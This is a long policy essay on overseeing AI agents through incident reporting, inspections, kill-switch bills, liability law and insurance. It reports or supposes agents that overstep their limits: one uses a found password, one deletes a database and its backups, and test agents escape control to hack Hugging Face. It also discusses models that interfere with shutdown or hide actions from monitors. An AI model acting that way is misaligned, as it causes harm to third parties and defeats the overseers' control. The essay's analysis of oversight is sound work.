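Suppose the recruitment agent cannot open a job description, finds a manager's password in another document, and uses it to finish the task. Nobody is hurt, and no law in force would require the provider to report this. Article 73 and the state laws probably would not have covered even the PocketOS deletion, which did cause harm, because a coding agent is not normally high-risk and nobody was killed or injured. The recruitment agent's misuse of the password might count as loss of control under the Kill Switch Act, which covers a model pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. But the duty to report would fall on the model's developer, who might never hear about the incident.

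Unauthorised acts are worth reporting even when they are harmless, because they usually precede harmful ones. If one in 50 causes harm, an authority that is told only about harmful acts will miss an average of 49 earlier warnings. But agents can commit thousands of unauthorised acts in a week, so a duty to report every one would make the useful reports hard to find. A better rule would require the firm to log them all, send the authority a count every three months, and report within 72 hours any act that got past a control, such as the use of the manager's password. The Advanced AI Framework published in June (Anthropic, 2026) moves a little in this direction, as it would require reports of stolen model weights even if nobody is hurt.

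### Random and triggered inspections

A firm that reports its own incidents can leave some out, so an authority also needs to inspect firms itself. It can inspect when something seems wrong, such as after a complaint, or choose firms at random. Triggered inspections find more faults per visit, but they depend on people noticing the harm, and customers whom the refund agent wrongly refuses rarely complain. Random inspections reach firms that nobody complains about and show how common a fault is across the industry.

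The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that the chance and size of a punishment together deter offenders. Suppose the retailer could save $55,000 a year by not paying a clerk to check its daily sample of refunds. An inspector visits 5% of retailers each year and notices the missing check in 80% of cases, so the chance of being caught is 4%. The fine must exceed $55,000 ÷ 0.04, or about $1.4 million, to make skipping the check unprofitable. If the inspector visits 20% of retailers, a fine of about $340,000 is enough.

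Fines cost an authority less than inspectors do, so it has a reason to set large fines and make few visits. But a retailer with $500,000 in assets cannot pay a $1.4 million fine, so the authority would have to visit nearly 14% of such firms a year to deter them. Courts may also be unwilling to impose a ruinous fine for a missing clerk.

Giving notice weakens an inspection. If a week's warning lets most retailers restore the check, and the inspector's chance of noticing that it was missing falls from 80% to 20%, the fine needed when there is a 5% chance of a visit rises to $5.5 million. Notice does less damage when the inspector wants to see old records, provided that someone outside the firm holds digital fingerprints of those records. The authority could therefore announce a review of last year's logs, so that the right staff are present, but test the current controls without warning.

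### The evidence from California's workplaces

Researchers can't easily tell from ordinary inspections whether inspections work, because inspectors often arrive just after an accident. Accident rates might then fall anyway, as an unusually bad year gives way to a normal one. California avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety agency had inspected at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but did not.

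Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and injury costs fell by 26%. The researchers estimated savings of about $355,000 per inspection over five years. They found no detectable effect on jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

This is good evidence that inspections can prevent harm without ruining firms, but it covers only the firms inspected. It does not measure how much the possibility of a visit deterred other firms, which is the effect in Becker's argument. It also does not separate the fear of a fine from the benefit of having an expert point out a hazard. The second effect might be larger for AI agents, because many deployers do not know what good controls look like.

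The researchers could also count injuries from workers' compensation records, which existed whether or not an inspector came. Nobody keeps a similar count of wrongly refused refunds, so an authority that starts random inspections of agents should send the same test complaints to inspected and uninspected retailers. Otherwise it won't know whether the inspections work.

### What an inspector of agents would visit

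A factory inspector can see an unguarded saw, but there is little to see in an office where a refund agent runs. The inspector's time is better spent on five things:

- **The payment software.** The inspector submits a $501 refund, and then two of $480 for the same order, to see whether the software holds them.
- **The logs.** The inspector picks 60 refunds and asks the retailer to reconstruct each one, including any blocked attempts.
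- **The alarms.** The inspector looks at how long alerts waited, who dismissed them and why.
- **The stop control.** The inspector asks whoever is on duty at night to halt the agent, and times it.
- **The agent.** The inspector sends it complaints under a false name and checks the answers.

Only the test of the night shift benefits much from an inspector being there in person. European market surveillance authorities can already inspect products without notice and obtain samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them do both remotely. For the recruitment agent, an inspector could repeat the provider's test with paired CVs. The operations agent is riskier to test, so the inspector should use a copy of the live system to check whether the agent can delete the backups.

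### Powers to order a stop

If an inspection finds a dangerous agent, someone needs the power to stop it. The Kill Switch Act would create such a power for AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power and offered by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include a model interfering with a shutdown, hiding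 its actions from a monitor or escaping its operator's control, even if no harm follows.

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then verify this by an audit, an on-site inspection or similar means. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the rules on emergency orders up to $20 million. These fines would be heavy for a company that earns $500 million a year, but not for the largest companies. By October, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, or $178 million a day, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). For a company of that size, the Attorney General's power under the bill to seek a court order probably matters more than the fine.

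The bill excludes anything that happens in "structured testing", so it might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, even though Lieu cited that incident as a reason for urgency (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The drafters could fix this by excluding tests only while their effects stay inside the test environment.

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic confirmed it had been circulating in Congress, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The draft has a much higher threshold. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.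 The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as reported | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident that has already happened | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Imminent risk above the thresholds, from one of three sources |
| Who decides | Homeland Security | Commerce Department, in a written finding | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
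| Does the stop wait for a court? | No, and an appeal does not suspend it | Not reported | Yes |

The Kill Switch Act lets the government act quickly, but not on a test result that only suggests an incident is likely. Anthropic's draft lets the government act on a forecast, but only after convincing a judge that a very large disaster is close.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The court would not have to defer to the department, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but Tech Times UK notes that this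 period starts when they finish their assessment. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks. On a similar schedule, an evaluator who saw a danger in the first week could lawfully wait more than two months to report it.

Anthropic has told lawmakers that it will rewrite its draft bill's provisions on overriding state laws. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the text did not include everything the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company's position may still be changing. On 30 November, its CEO, Amodei, set out five principles for AI legislation and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

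### Abuse, dependent services and public weights

The main argument for Anthropic's caution is a realistic worry that a government could use a stop power against a company it dislikes. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models. Politico adds that other governments were growing wary of Washington's apparent control over models used around the world. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would be treated as denied, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. The bill also defines loss of control so broadly that an official could find an example at almost any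 company.

But the June controls also show that the government can already block a model without a law written for the purpose. A statute with clear triggers and a fast appeal might restrain officials more than no statute would. For imminent dangers, Anthropic's June framework suggests letting an emergency order take effect at once but expire after a set period unless a court upholds it. This is a good compromise, and adopting it would improve the leaked draft.

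A stop can also hurt people who rely on the agent. If the government shut down the model behind the refund agent because of an incident elsewhere, the retailer would need about 42 clerks the next morning to do the agent's work. A hospital could be much worse off. Under the Kill Switch Act, the department must consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. But an earlier version could have the same fault, and the retailer may not have tested it with its current instructions. Legislators could require firms that run essential services to practise working without their agents for a day.

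Ordering a developer to shut down a model whose weights are public cannot stop the copies that other people may have downloaded. When Rep. Ted Lieu urged Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch bill, he spoke of "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar mechanism, so a company that only publishes weights may fall outside it. The department could order hosting companies that meet the thresholds to stop serving the model, but it could not order a person to stop running it on their own computers. For models with public weights, it is better to intervene before publication and at the services an agent needs, such as a payment company, which can refuse an agent's transfers no matter who runs the model.

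### From the first sign to the halt

The total harm an agent does before people stop it depends on how much it does each day and how long they take to notice, decide and act. Suppose an update makes the refund agent wrongly refuse 1,000 valid $40 claims a day. Customers start sending angry emails the same morning.

| How the agent stops | Time from the first sign | Customers wrongly refused | Money withheld |
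|---|---|---|---|
| Software pauses it when refusals jump | 1 hour | about 42 | about $1,700 |
| A clerk finds the fault in the daily sample | 1 day | 1,000 | $40,000 |
| The retailer investigates first | 7 days | 7,000 | $280,000 |
| The firm reports on day 15 and an authority takes five more days | 20 days | 20,000 | $800,000 |
| The same, but a court takes another 30 days | 50 days | 50,000 | $2 million |

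The last two rows make the law look more effective than it is, because no current rule would require anyone to report this fault. At $40,000 a day, the agent would take almost seven years to reach the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold and more than 68 years to reach the $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's draft. Such powers are meant for disasters, so a legislator who wants to protect the retailer's customers has to require a stop that the retailer can trigger itself.

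An automatic pause can be sensitive because a false alarm does little harm. If the agent normally refuses 100 claims an hour, the fault would raise that to about 142. Software that paused the agent at 130 refusals would catch the fault within the first hour about 85% of the time. If claims arrived evenly, it would pause an agent without the fault only about once every three weeks. Each false alarm would delay some 400 refunds until a clerk had checked. Shutting down a whole model on equally weak evidence would be reckless, since thousands of businesses might depend on it.

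Halting the operations agent usually only prevents the next deletion. Halting the refund agent does not repay its customers, but if the log includes refusals, the retailer can find and re-review every claim the agent refused after the update.

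## Holding firms liable after harm

People harmed by an AI agent usually have to sue for compensation. The Trump administration also wants the threat of lawsuits to keep AI safe. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Eastland also reports that legal experts doubt those laws are strong enough, and that few precedents settle who pays when an agent causes harm.

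To recover damages, a claimant needs a harm that the law recognises, a defendant, a fault or defect, a causal link, an answer to any defences, and someone able to pay. Suppose a software company runs booking systems for 400 small businesses. It buys its operations agent from a provider, which built the agent on a developer's model. An engineer tells the agent to free up storage, and it deletes the live database and the backups. The businesses lose $20,000 each, or $8 million in total, but the software company has only $3 million in assets.

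### The harm and the defendant

Courts award damages more readily for injuries and broken objects than for lost bookings. Under the economic loss rule in American law, someone who has suffered only a financial loss usually cannot recover it from a stranger through a negligence or product liability claim. Courts disagree about whether deleted data count as damaged property. The 400 businesses can sue the software company for breach of contract instead, but software contracts often cap damages at about a year's fees. If each business pays $3,000 a year, with that cap they would recover at most $1.2 million in total. A driver who had booked a car through one of them and then had to pay more elsewhere has no contract with the software company and would probably get nothing from it.

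The agent cannot be the defendant, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. If a human engineer had carelessly deleted the database, the employer would be liable even if it had trained and supervised the engineer well. This vicarious liability depends on a person having done something wrong, so with an agent, the claimants usually have to show that the company itself was careless, for instance in letting the agent delete backups. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in September that the reports on the Hugging Face break-in would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

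That leaves the software company, the provider and the developer, each of which can blame the other two. A model bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) would let courts hold such firms "jointly and severally" liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any of them. Suppose a court finds the software company 70% responsible for an $8 million loss and the developer 30%. If each firm owes only its own share, the developer pays $2.4 million and the software company pays the $3 million it has, leaving the victims $2.6 million short. Under joint and several liability, the developer also covers the shortfall, paying $5 million in total. That seems harsh for 30% of the blame, but it gives the developer a reason to care whether customers with little money let its model delete backups.

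In a law journal comment, Pearson (2026) argues for protecting end users from negligence claims because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. That makes sense for someone who asks a chatbot a question, but it would be a poor rule for the software company, which could have prevented the loss by changing one permission.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

A firm is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes decide this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Suppose a company would lose $8 million if its AI agent destroyed all its data. Storing the backups under a password the agent never sees costs $30,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of that loss from 1% to 0.1%. The precaution prevents an expected loss of $72,000 a year, so a company that goes without it is negligent under this test. Claimants can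 make this argument because the precaution is simple. Showing what a developer should have done differently in training is much harder, because outsiders know little about the process and common practice may be only a few months old.

American courts hold firms strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they were, for harm from a few activities that stay dangerous whatever precautions people take, such as blasting. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would shift the risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues from AI. Ohm also urged Congress to adopt it for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Another Future of Life Institute model bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would impose strict liability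 only for catastrophic harm from frontier models.

Strict liability suits agents in one respect, because nobody has to explain why the model deleted the database. But the rule works best when it applies to the firm that can prevent the harm most cheaply. If the developer alone were strictly liable for the deletion, the software company would have less reason to spend $30,000 on a separate password.

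Product liability lies between the two. The claimant has to show that a design flaw, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning made the product defective. For design defects, many American states require proof that a safer design was feasible, which makes the test much like the one for negligence. If an agent wrongly deletes data once in 50,000 tasks, it is hard to call the agent defective or sound without a benchmark, such as how often human engineers or competing agents make the same mistake.

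Courts have not settled whether software is a product. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026) finds that rules written for tangible goods have produced inconsistent results for software and AI. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim proceed over a chatbot app that had allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide, but did not decide whether the app was defective (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*). An agent that a company runs on its own servers is less like an ordinary consumer product than a chatbot app is.

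### Causation when the records are missing

Suppose the operations agent deleted the database because a second agent had reported that the database was an unused copy. A person suing for negligence has to connect the loss to a particular firm's lack of care. The lawyer Charles (2026) argues in *The Real Problem with AI Might Be a Legal One* that when several automated systems contribute to a decision, the evidence for that connection may never have existed.

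A civil claimant normally has to show that their account is more likely true than not. If the surviving evidence suggests a 40% chance that the company's carelessness caused the deletion, the 400 businesses get nothing. A company that routinely erases its logs after a week may therefore do better in court than one that keeps them. Courts can punish a firm for destroying evidence, but usually only if the firm already had a duty to keep it.

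Shifting the burden of proof removes much of this advantage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes this shift for products that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the firm to disclose its evidence. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The firm can rebut these presumptions, most obviously with good logs.

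The 400 businesses could not use the directive, however, because only individuals can claim under it. It covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If the agent had wiped family photographs from a storage service, their owners might have a claim. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help a rejected job applicant or a customer refused a refund. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

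### Defences and foreseeability

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The software company therefore cannot avoid liability by saying that the agent decided to delete the backups. The law still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so the company's lawyers can argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion.

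Negligence law generally makes a firm pay only for the kinds of harm it should have foreseen, so the outcome often depends on how broadly a court describes the harm, as two British cases from the 1960s show. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, workers left a paraffin lamp beside an open manhole. A boy knocked it in, and an explosion burned him. Nobody had expected an explosion, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving a lamp there, so the boy won. In *Doughty v Turner*, a worker knocked a cover into a bath of molten chemicals, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a colleague. The colleague lost because the court thought a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not.

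Suppose our agent found an old password in a forgotten file and used it to delete backups held by another company. Whether a court finds this predictable depends on how broadly it frames the question. Probably no one could have predicted that exact sequence, but it has been predictable at least since the PocketOS deletion that an agent with broad access might delete something important.

Developers can fairly object to the broad version. If "the AI might do something harmful" is specific enough, every harm is foreseeable, and negligence becomes strict liability without any legislature choosing it. A better test is whether a reasonable precaution against a known danger would have prevented the harm. Removing old passwords and limiting the agent's access would have stopped the deletion whichever route the agent took, so the strange route should not excuse the company. But if a model hid a fault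 in its code that every test known at the time missed, nobody could name such a precaution, and a negligence claim should fail. Only strict liability would then compensate the victims.

Under the EU directive, a manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover while the product was under its control, though member states can restrict this defence. A developer cannot rely on its own ignorance, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect.

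Each incident also leaves developers with fewer harms they can claim not to have foreseen. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it did not know its agents might do that.

### Three American proposals

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products, which would settle the argument over whether software counts as one (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The bill would override state law only where the two conflict (Leake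 & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). It refers to harm to a "business or consumer", so companies could probably bring claims under it too (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AI LEAD Act*).

When applied to agents, its weakness is how it treats deployers. A deployer would be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is available and solvent. This helps victims find someone who can pay. But giving an agent permission to delete backups may be neither a modification nor a misuse. In our example, the software company could then be dismissed from the case, even though it made the most avoidable mistake.

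Hawley's second bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, covers only hacking. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No OpenAI employee told the company's agents to attack Hugging Face. Johnson quotes Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department cybercrime official, as saying he would not bring a charge under the current law.

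Hawley and Murphy announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. A report from Taiwan by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the act's terms. An operator would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

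Every leading developer tests its models for hacking ability and knows that they can hack. The second condition for developers would therefore almost always be met, and the argument would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. That test is sensible for damages but severe for a crime, since Murphy says that executives could go to prison. Legislators might want to reserve prison for those who ignored a known danger. The bill would not cover our deletion if the agent used permissions the company had given it, but it might if the agent used a forgotten password to get into another company's storage.

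Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is at an earlier stage. She released a discussion draft on 7 October 2026 (Targeted News Service). It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Existing law treats third parties worst, such as the driver with the lost booking, who has no contract with any of the firms. The final text would have to allow claims for purely financial loss to help that driver.

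| | What it changes | Would it help the 400 businesses? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | AI systems count as products | Perhaps, mainly against the developer | Introduced September 2025 |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | Only if the agent broke into a system | Introduced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Easier claims by third parties against developers | Depends on the final text | Discussion draft |
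| EU Product Liability Directive | Software counts as a product; easier proof | No, because they are businesses | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's AB 316 | No defence that the AI acted autonomously | Yes, if they sue in California | In force since January 2026 |

The January deadline applies to the two introduced bills as well.

### California's suit against OpenAI

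California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, 18 weeks after its agents' attack on Hugging Face ended. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws. One forbids unfair competition, which includes misleading the public. The other concerns public nuisance, which is conduct that harms the public at large, such as polluting a river.

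The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it had assured the public it ran such tests under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations, although OpenAI's technical report describes several of the missed signs.

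On the question suggested above, California has the stronger argument. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", a claim that depends on whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A developer that tests whether models can hack, with their safeguards removed, should expect that they might hack something outside the test, even though hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a message board to find out how a test worked. Better isolation was a reasonable precaution and would probably have prevented the attack.

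The state wants penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to remedy the danger. California law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each act of unfair competition, so the total depends on what counts as one act. If each of the 41 servers on which agents ran commands counts once, the maximum is about $100,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI. If each of a million misled users counts, it is $2.5 billion. The order could matter more than the penalties, because a judge could require OpenAI to isolate and monitor future tests, and a lawsuit about past harm would then set a rule that applies before the next test begins.

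A defendant in California has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due in early December. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. This may help OpenAI deny that it knew, but it also suggests that its monitoring failed. OpenAI could also argue that the attack is over and nothing is left to remedy. The complaint already addresses this argument by listing later incidents, including access to foreign government databases that held health information.

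The suit also shows how hard it is to get evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The 400 businesses in our example would start with less power to demand documents than an attorney general.

Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT earlier in 2026. Of the ten counts, two are for negligence and two are for product liability (The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). California's case uses neither theory. Product liability would fit California's case poorly because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI had never sold.

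Hugging Face would receive none of the penalties and would have to bring its own claim. The case may also take years. Santa Clara County and other Californian authorities sued makers of lead paint for public nuisance in 2000, and the case ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. OpenAI will have replaced both of the models involved long before a case that long ends.

### Harms that damages do not reach

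Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that better liability rules could restrain AI companies. But even a claimant who could prove every part of their case may get little if the defendant has few assets, the loss is small or money cannot repair the damage.

The software company in our example cannot pay in full. Even if its contracts did not cap damages, the 400 businesses would share its $3 million and recover at most 37.5 cents for each dollar lost. Like the thinly funded firm in the earlier example, the company would skip the $30,000 precaution, which would save it only $27,000 a year (0.9% of $3 million).

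Compulsory insurance can correct this. Suppose the law requires cover of $8 million and an insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The premium is $80,000 a year if the agent can delete the backups and $8,000 if it cannot, so the company saves $72,000 in premiums by spending $30,000 on the precaution. But this works only if the insurer checks the agent's permissions. If it charges every company the same premium, the company has no more reason than before to buy the precaution. The insurer would make this check before any harm occurred, in effect acting as a private inspector.

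Small losses spread across many customers need a different remedy, because few people would hire a lawyer over a $20 refund. A class action can combine thousands of small claims, but many American retailers' terms require customers to give up that right and arbitrate individually. A public authority can sue without the customers' agreement, as California has done.

Some harms are too large for any company or insurer to pay for, or kill the people who would have sued. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed that courts add damages for near misses, smaller incidents that could easily have been disasters. Suppose careless testing creates a one-in-a-million chance each year of a $5 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $5 million a year. If it also causes one small break-in a year, adding $5 million to the damages for each break-in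 would make the developer pay for the full expected loss.

Nobody knows whether the one-in-a-million figure is right. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the right sum is $500 million. American courts also limit punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a break-in that cost its victim $200,000 would usually support less than $2 million. A legislature could avoid that limit by charging a fixed fee for each serious loss of control. Developers would know the fee in advance, though it would still rest on a guess about the risk.

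### What insurers cover

A company's existing insurance may not cover harm caused by its agent. The standard American general liability policy does not count electronic data as tangible property, so it would probably not pay for the deleted database in our example. Cyber insurance covers data, but many policies pay only after a security breach, and an agent that uses its own valid permissions may not have breached anything. Insurance for technology companies' professional mistakes is a better fit, unless the insurer has excluded AI.

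Such exclusions are spreading. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Other insurers sell specialist cover. Since 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London have backed a policy from the start-up Armilla that can pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. A deployer should therefore ask in writing whether its policy covers lost data and acts that the agent had permission to carry out.

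Insurers' caution about agents is reasonable, because many agents share one model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 software companies for $8 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a disaster in any year. If the disasters are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims, or $80 million, and can set premiums to cover that. But if the companies all use the same model and a faulty update causes 200 of them to lose their databases on the same day, the insurer owes $1.6 billion.

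Firms could therefore be unable to buy the insurance that a law requires. Nuclear power had a similar problem, which the US still addresses through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor owners must buy private insurance, and if damages from an accident exceed that coverage, they all contribute to a shared fund. In return, the law caps what they owe. AI developers could share losses in the same way, though a cap would leave victims of the largest harms only partly compensated.

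## Combining the checks: three agents under current law and proposals

An insurer will want to know who else has checked an agent before covering it, and usually nobody outside the firm has. The table shows which of the six moments of review each of the main laws, bills and voluntary schemes covers. "Requires" means the firm must do something at that moment, such as test, report or pay. "Requires outsider" means someone outside the firm must check the agent even if nobody has complained. A dash means the law, bill or scheme does not cover that moment.

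| Instrument | Status | Model release | Agent release or change | Audit | Single action | In use | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; high-risk rules from December 2027 | Requires (largest models) | Requires (listed uses) | – | Requires a way to step in | Requires | – |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Law; New York's from January 2027 | Requires | – | – | – | Requires | – |
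| EU Product Liability Directive | Law, for products sold after 9 December 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | Requires |
| Negligence law, with California's AB 316 | Law | – | – | – | – | – | Requires |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary | Encourages | – | – | – | – | – |
| White House accord | Voluntary | – | – | Encourages | – | Encourages | – |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | – | – | Encourages | – | – | – |
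| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | – | Encourages | Encourages | Encourages | Encourages | – |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Proposal | Requires outsider | – | – | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Requires | – | Requires outsider | – | Requires | – |
| AI AGENT Act | Proposal | – | Requires outsider | Encourages | – | Requires | – |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposal | – | – | Encourages | – | Encourages | – |
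| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | – | – | – | – | Requires | – |
| AI LEAD Act, Hawley-Murphy bill, CLAIM draft | Proposals | – | – | – | – | – | Requires |

All three entries that require an outside party come from bills. The AI Act does not require an outside assessor for any of the three example agents. The column for single actions has the fewest entries, although a check at the moment of action is the most valuable for an operations agent.

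### The first outside look at each agent

Suppose that all three agents are already at work, each with a fault its owner has not noticed.

The first outsider required to review the refund agent's conduct is the judge or arbitrator who receives a customer's claim. Few customers will sue over $20, so that review may never happen, and customers would together go on losing nearly $1.5 million a year. None of the bills would change this, because the AI AGENT Act would register the shopper's agent, not the retailer's, and the frontier bills deal with far larger harms.

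Suppose the recruitment agent ranks 1,000 applicants a week, half of them women, and shortlists 30% of the men but only 25% of equally qualified women. Then 25 women a week miss a place they should have had. In the EU, the provider will have to assess and register the agent from December 2027, but no authority has to read the provider's file before the agent is sold. The first outsider required to examine the agent will be a court, or an authority that receives the provider's own report of a breach of discrimination law. If that takes two years, 2,600 women will have missed a place.

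New York City does better on timing. Since 2023, employers there have needed an independent bias audit of an automated hiring tool no more than a year before they use it. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and race. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish a bad result and still use the tool. This agent's result would not look bad anyway, because it selects women at 83% of the rate for men, and US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 80% as the warning sign.

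No law requires anyone outside the software company to review the operations agent before it deletes the database. The 400 businesses will notice within minutes, but by then they will have lost $8 million, and the company has only $3 million. The FRONTIER Act would send auditors to the developer of the underlying model, which does not know what permissions the software company granted.

This gap matters most because nobody can restore the data once the backups are gone, and the firm cannot pay for the loss. The retailer can still repay its customers and the employer can still reconsider its applicants, however late and imperfectly. Requiring the company that stores the backups to keep them for 30 days after any deletion order, whoever sends it, would close most of the gap. As with the SEC's rule for brokers, the duty would fall on the firm that controls the connection, so the agent could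 not switch off the check.

If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping 50 terabytes for the extra month costs $1,000. An inspector could test the duty by deleting a dummy backup and asking for it back the next day. The rule would need an exception for people's legal right to have their data erased, and a company that keeps backups on its own servers would need a separate arrangement. The businesses might still lose a day or two of bookings, and the agent could still leak data or install bad code.

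### Does passing a review protect a firm from lawsuits?

Firms that submit to a review often want protection from lawsuits in return, but American courts do not usually give it. A firm can tell the jury that it followed every safety rule, but the jury may still decide that a careful firm would have done more.

Federal law sometimes goes further and overrides state-law claims. Henry and colleagues contrast two Supreme Court decisions. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter had burst inside a patient's artery, and the court ruled 8 to 1 that the FDA's approval of the device barred his claim. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost part of her arm because of an injection, and the court ruled 6 to 3 that the FDA's approval of the drug and its label did not bar her claim.

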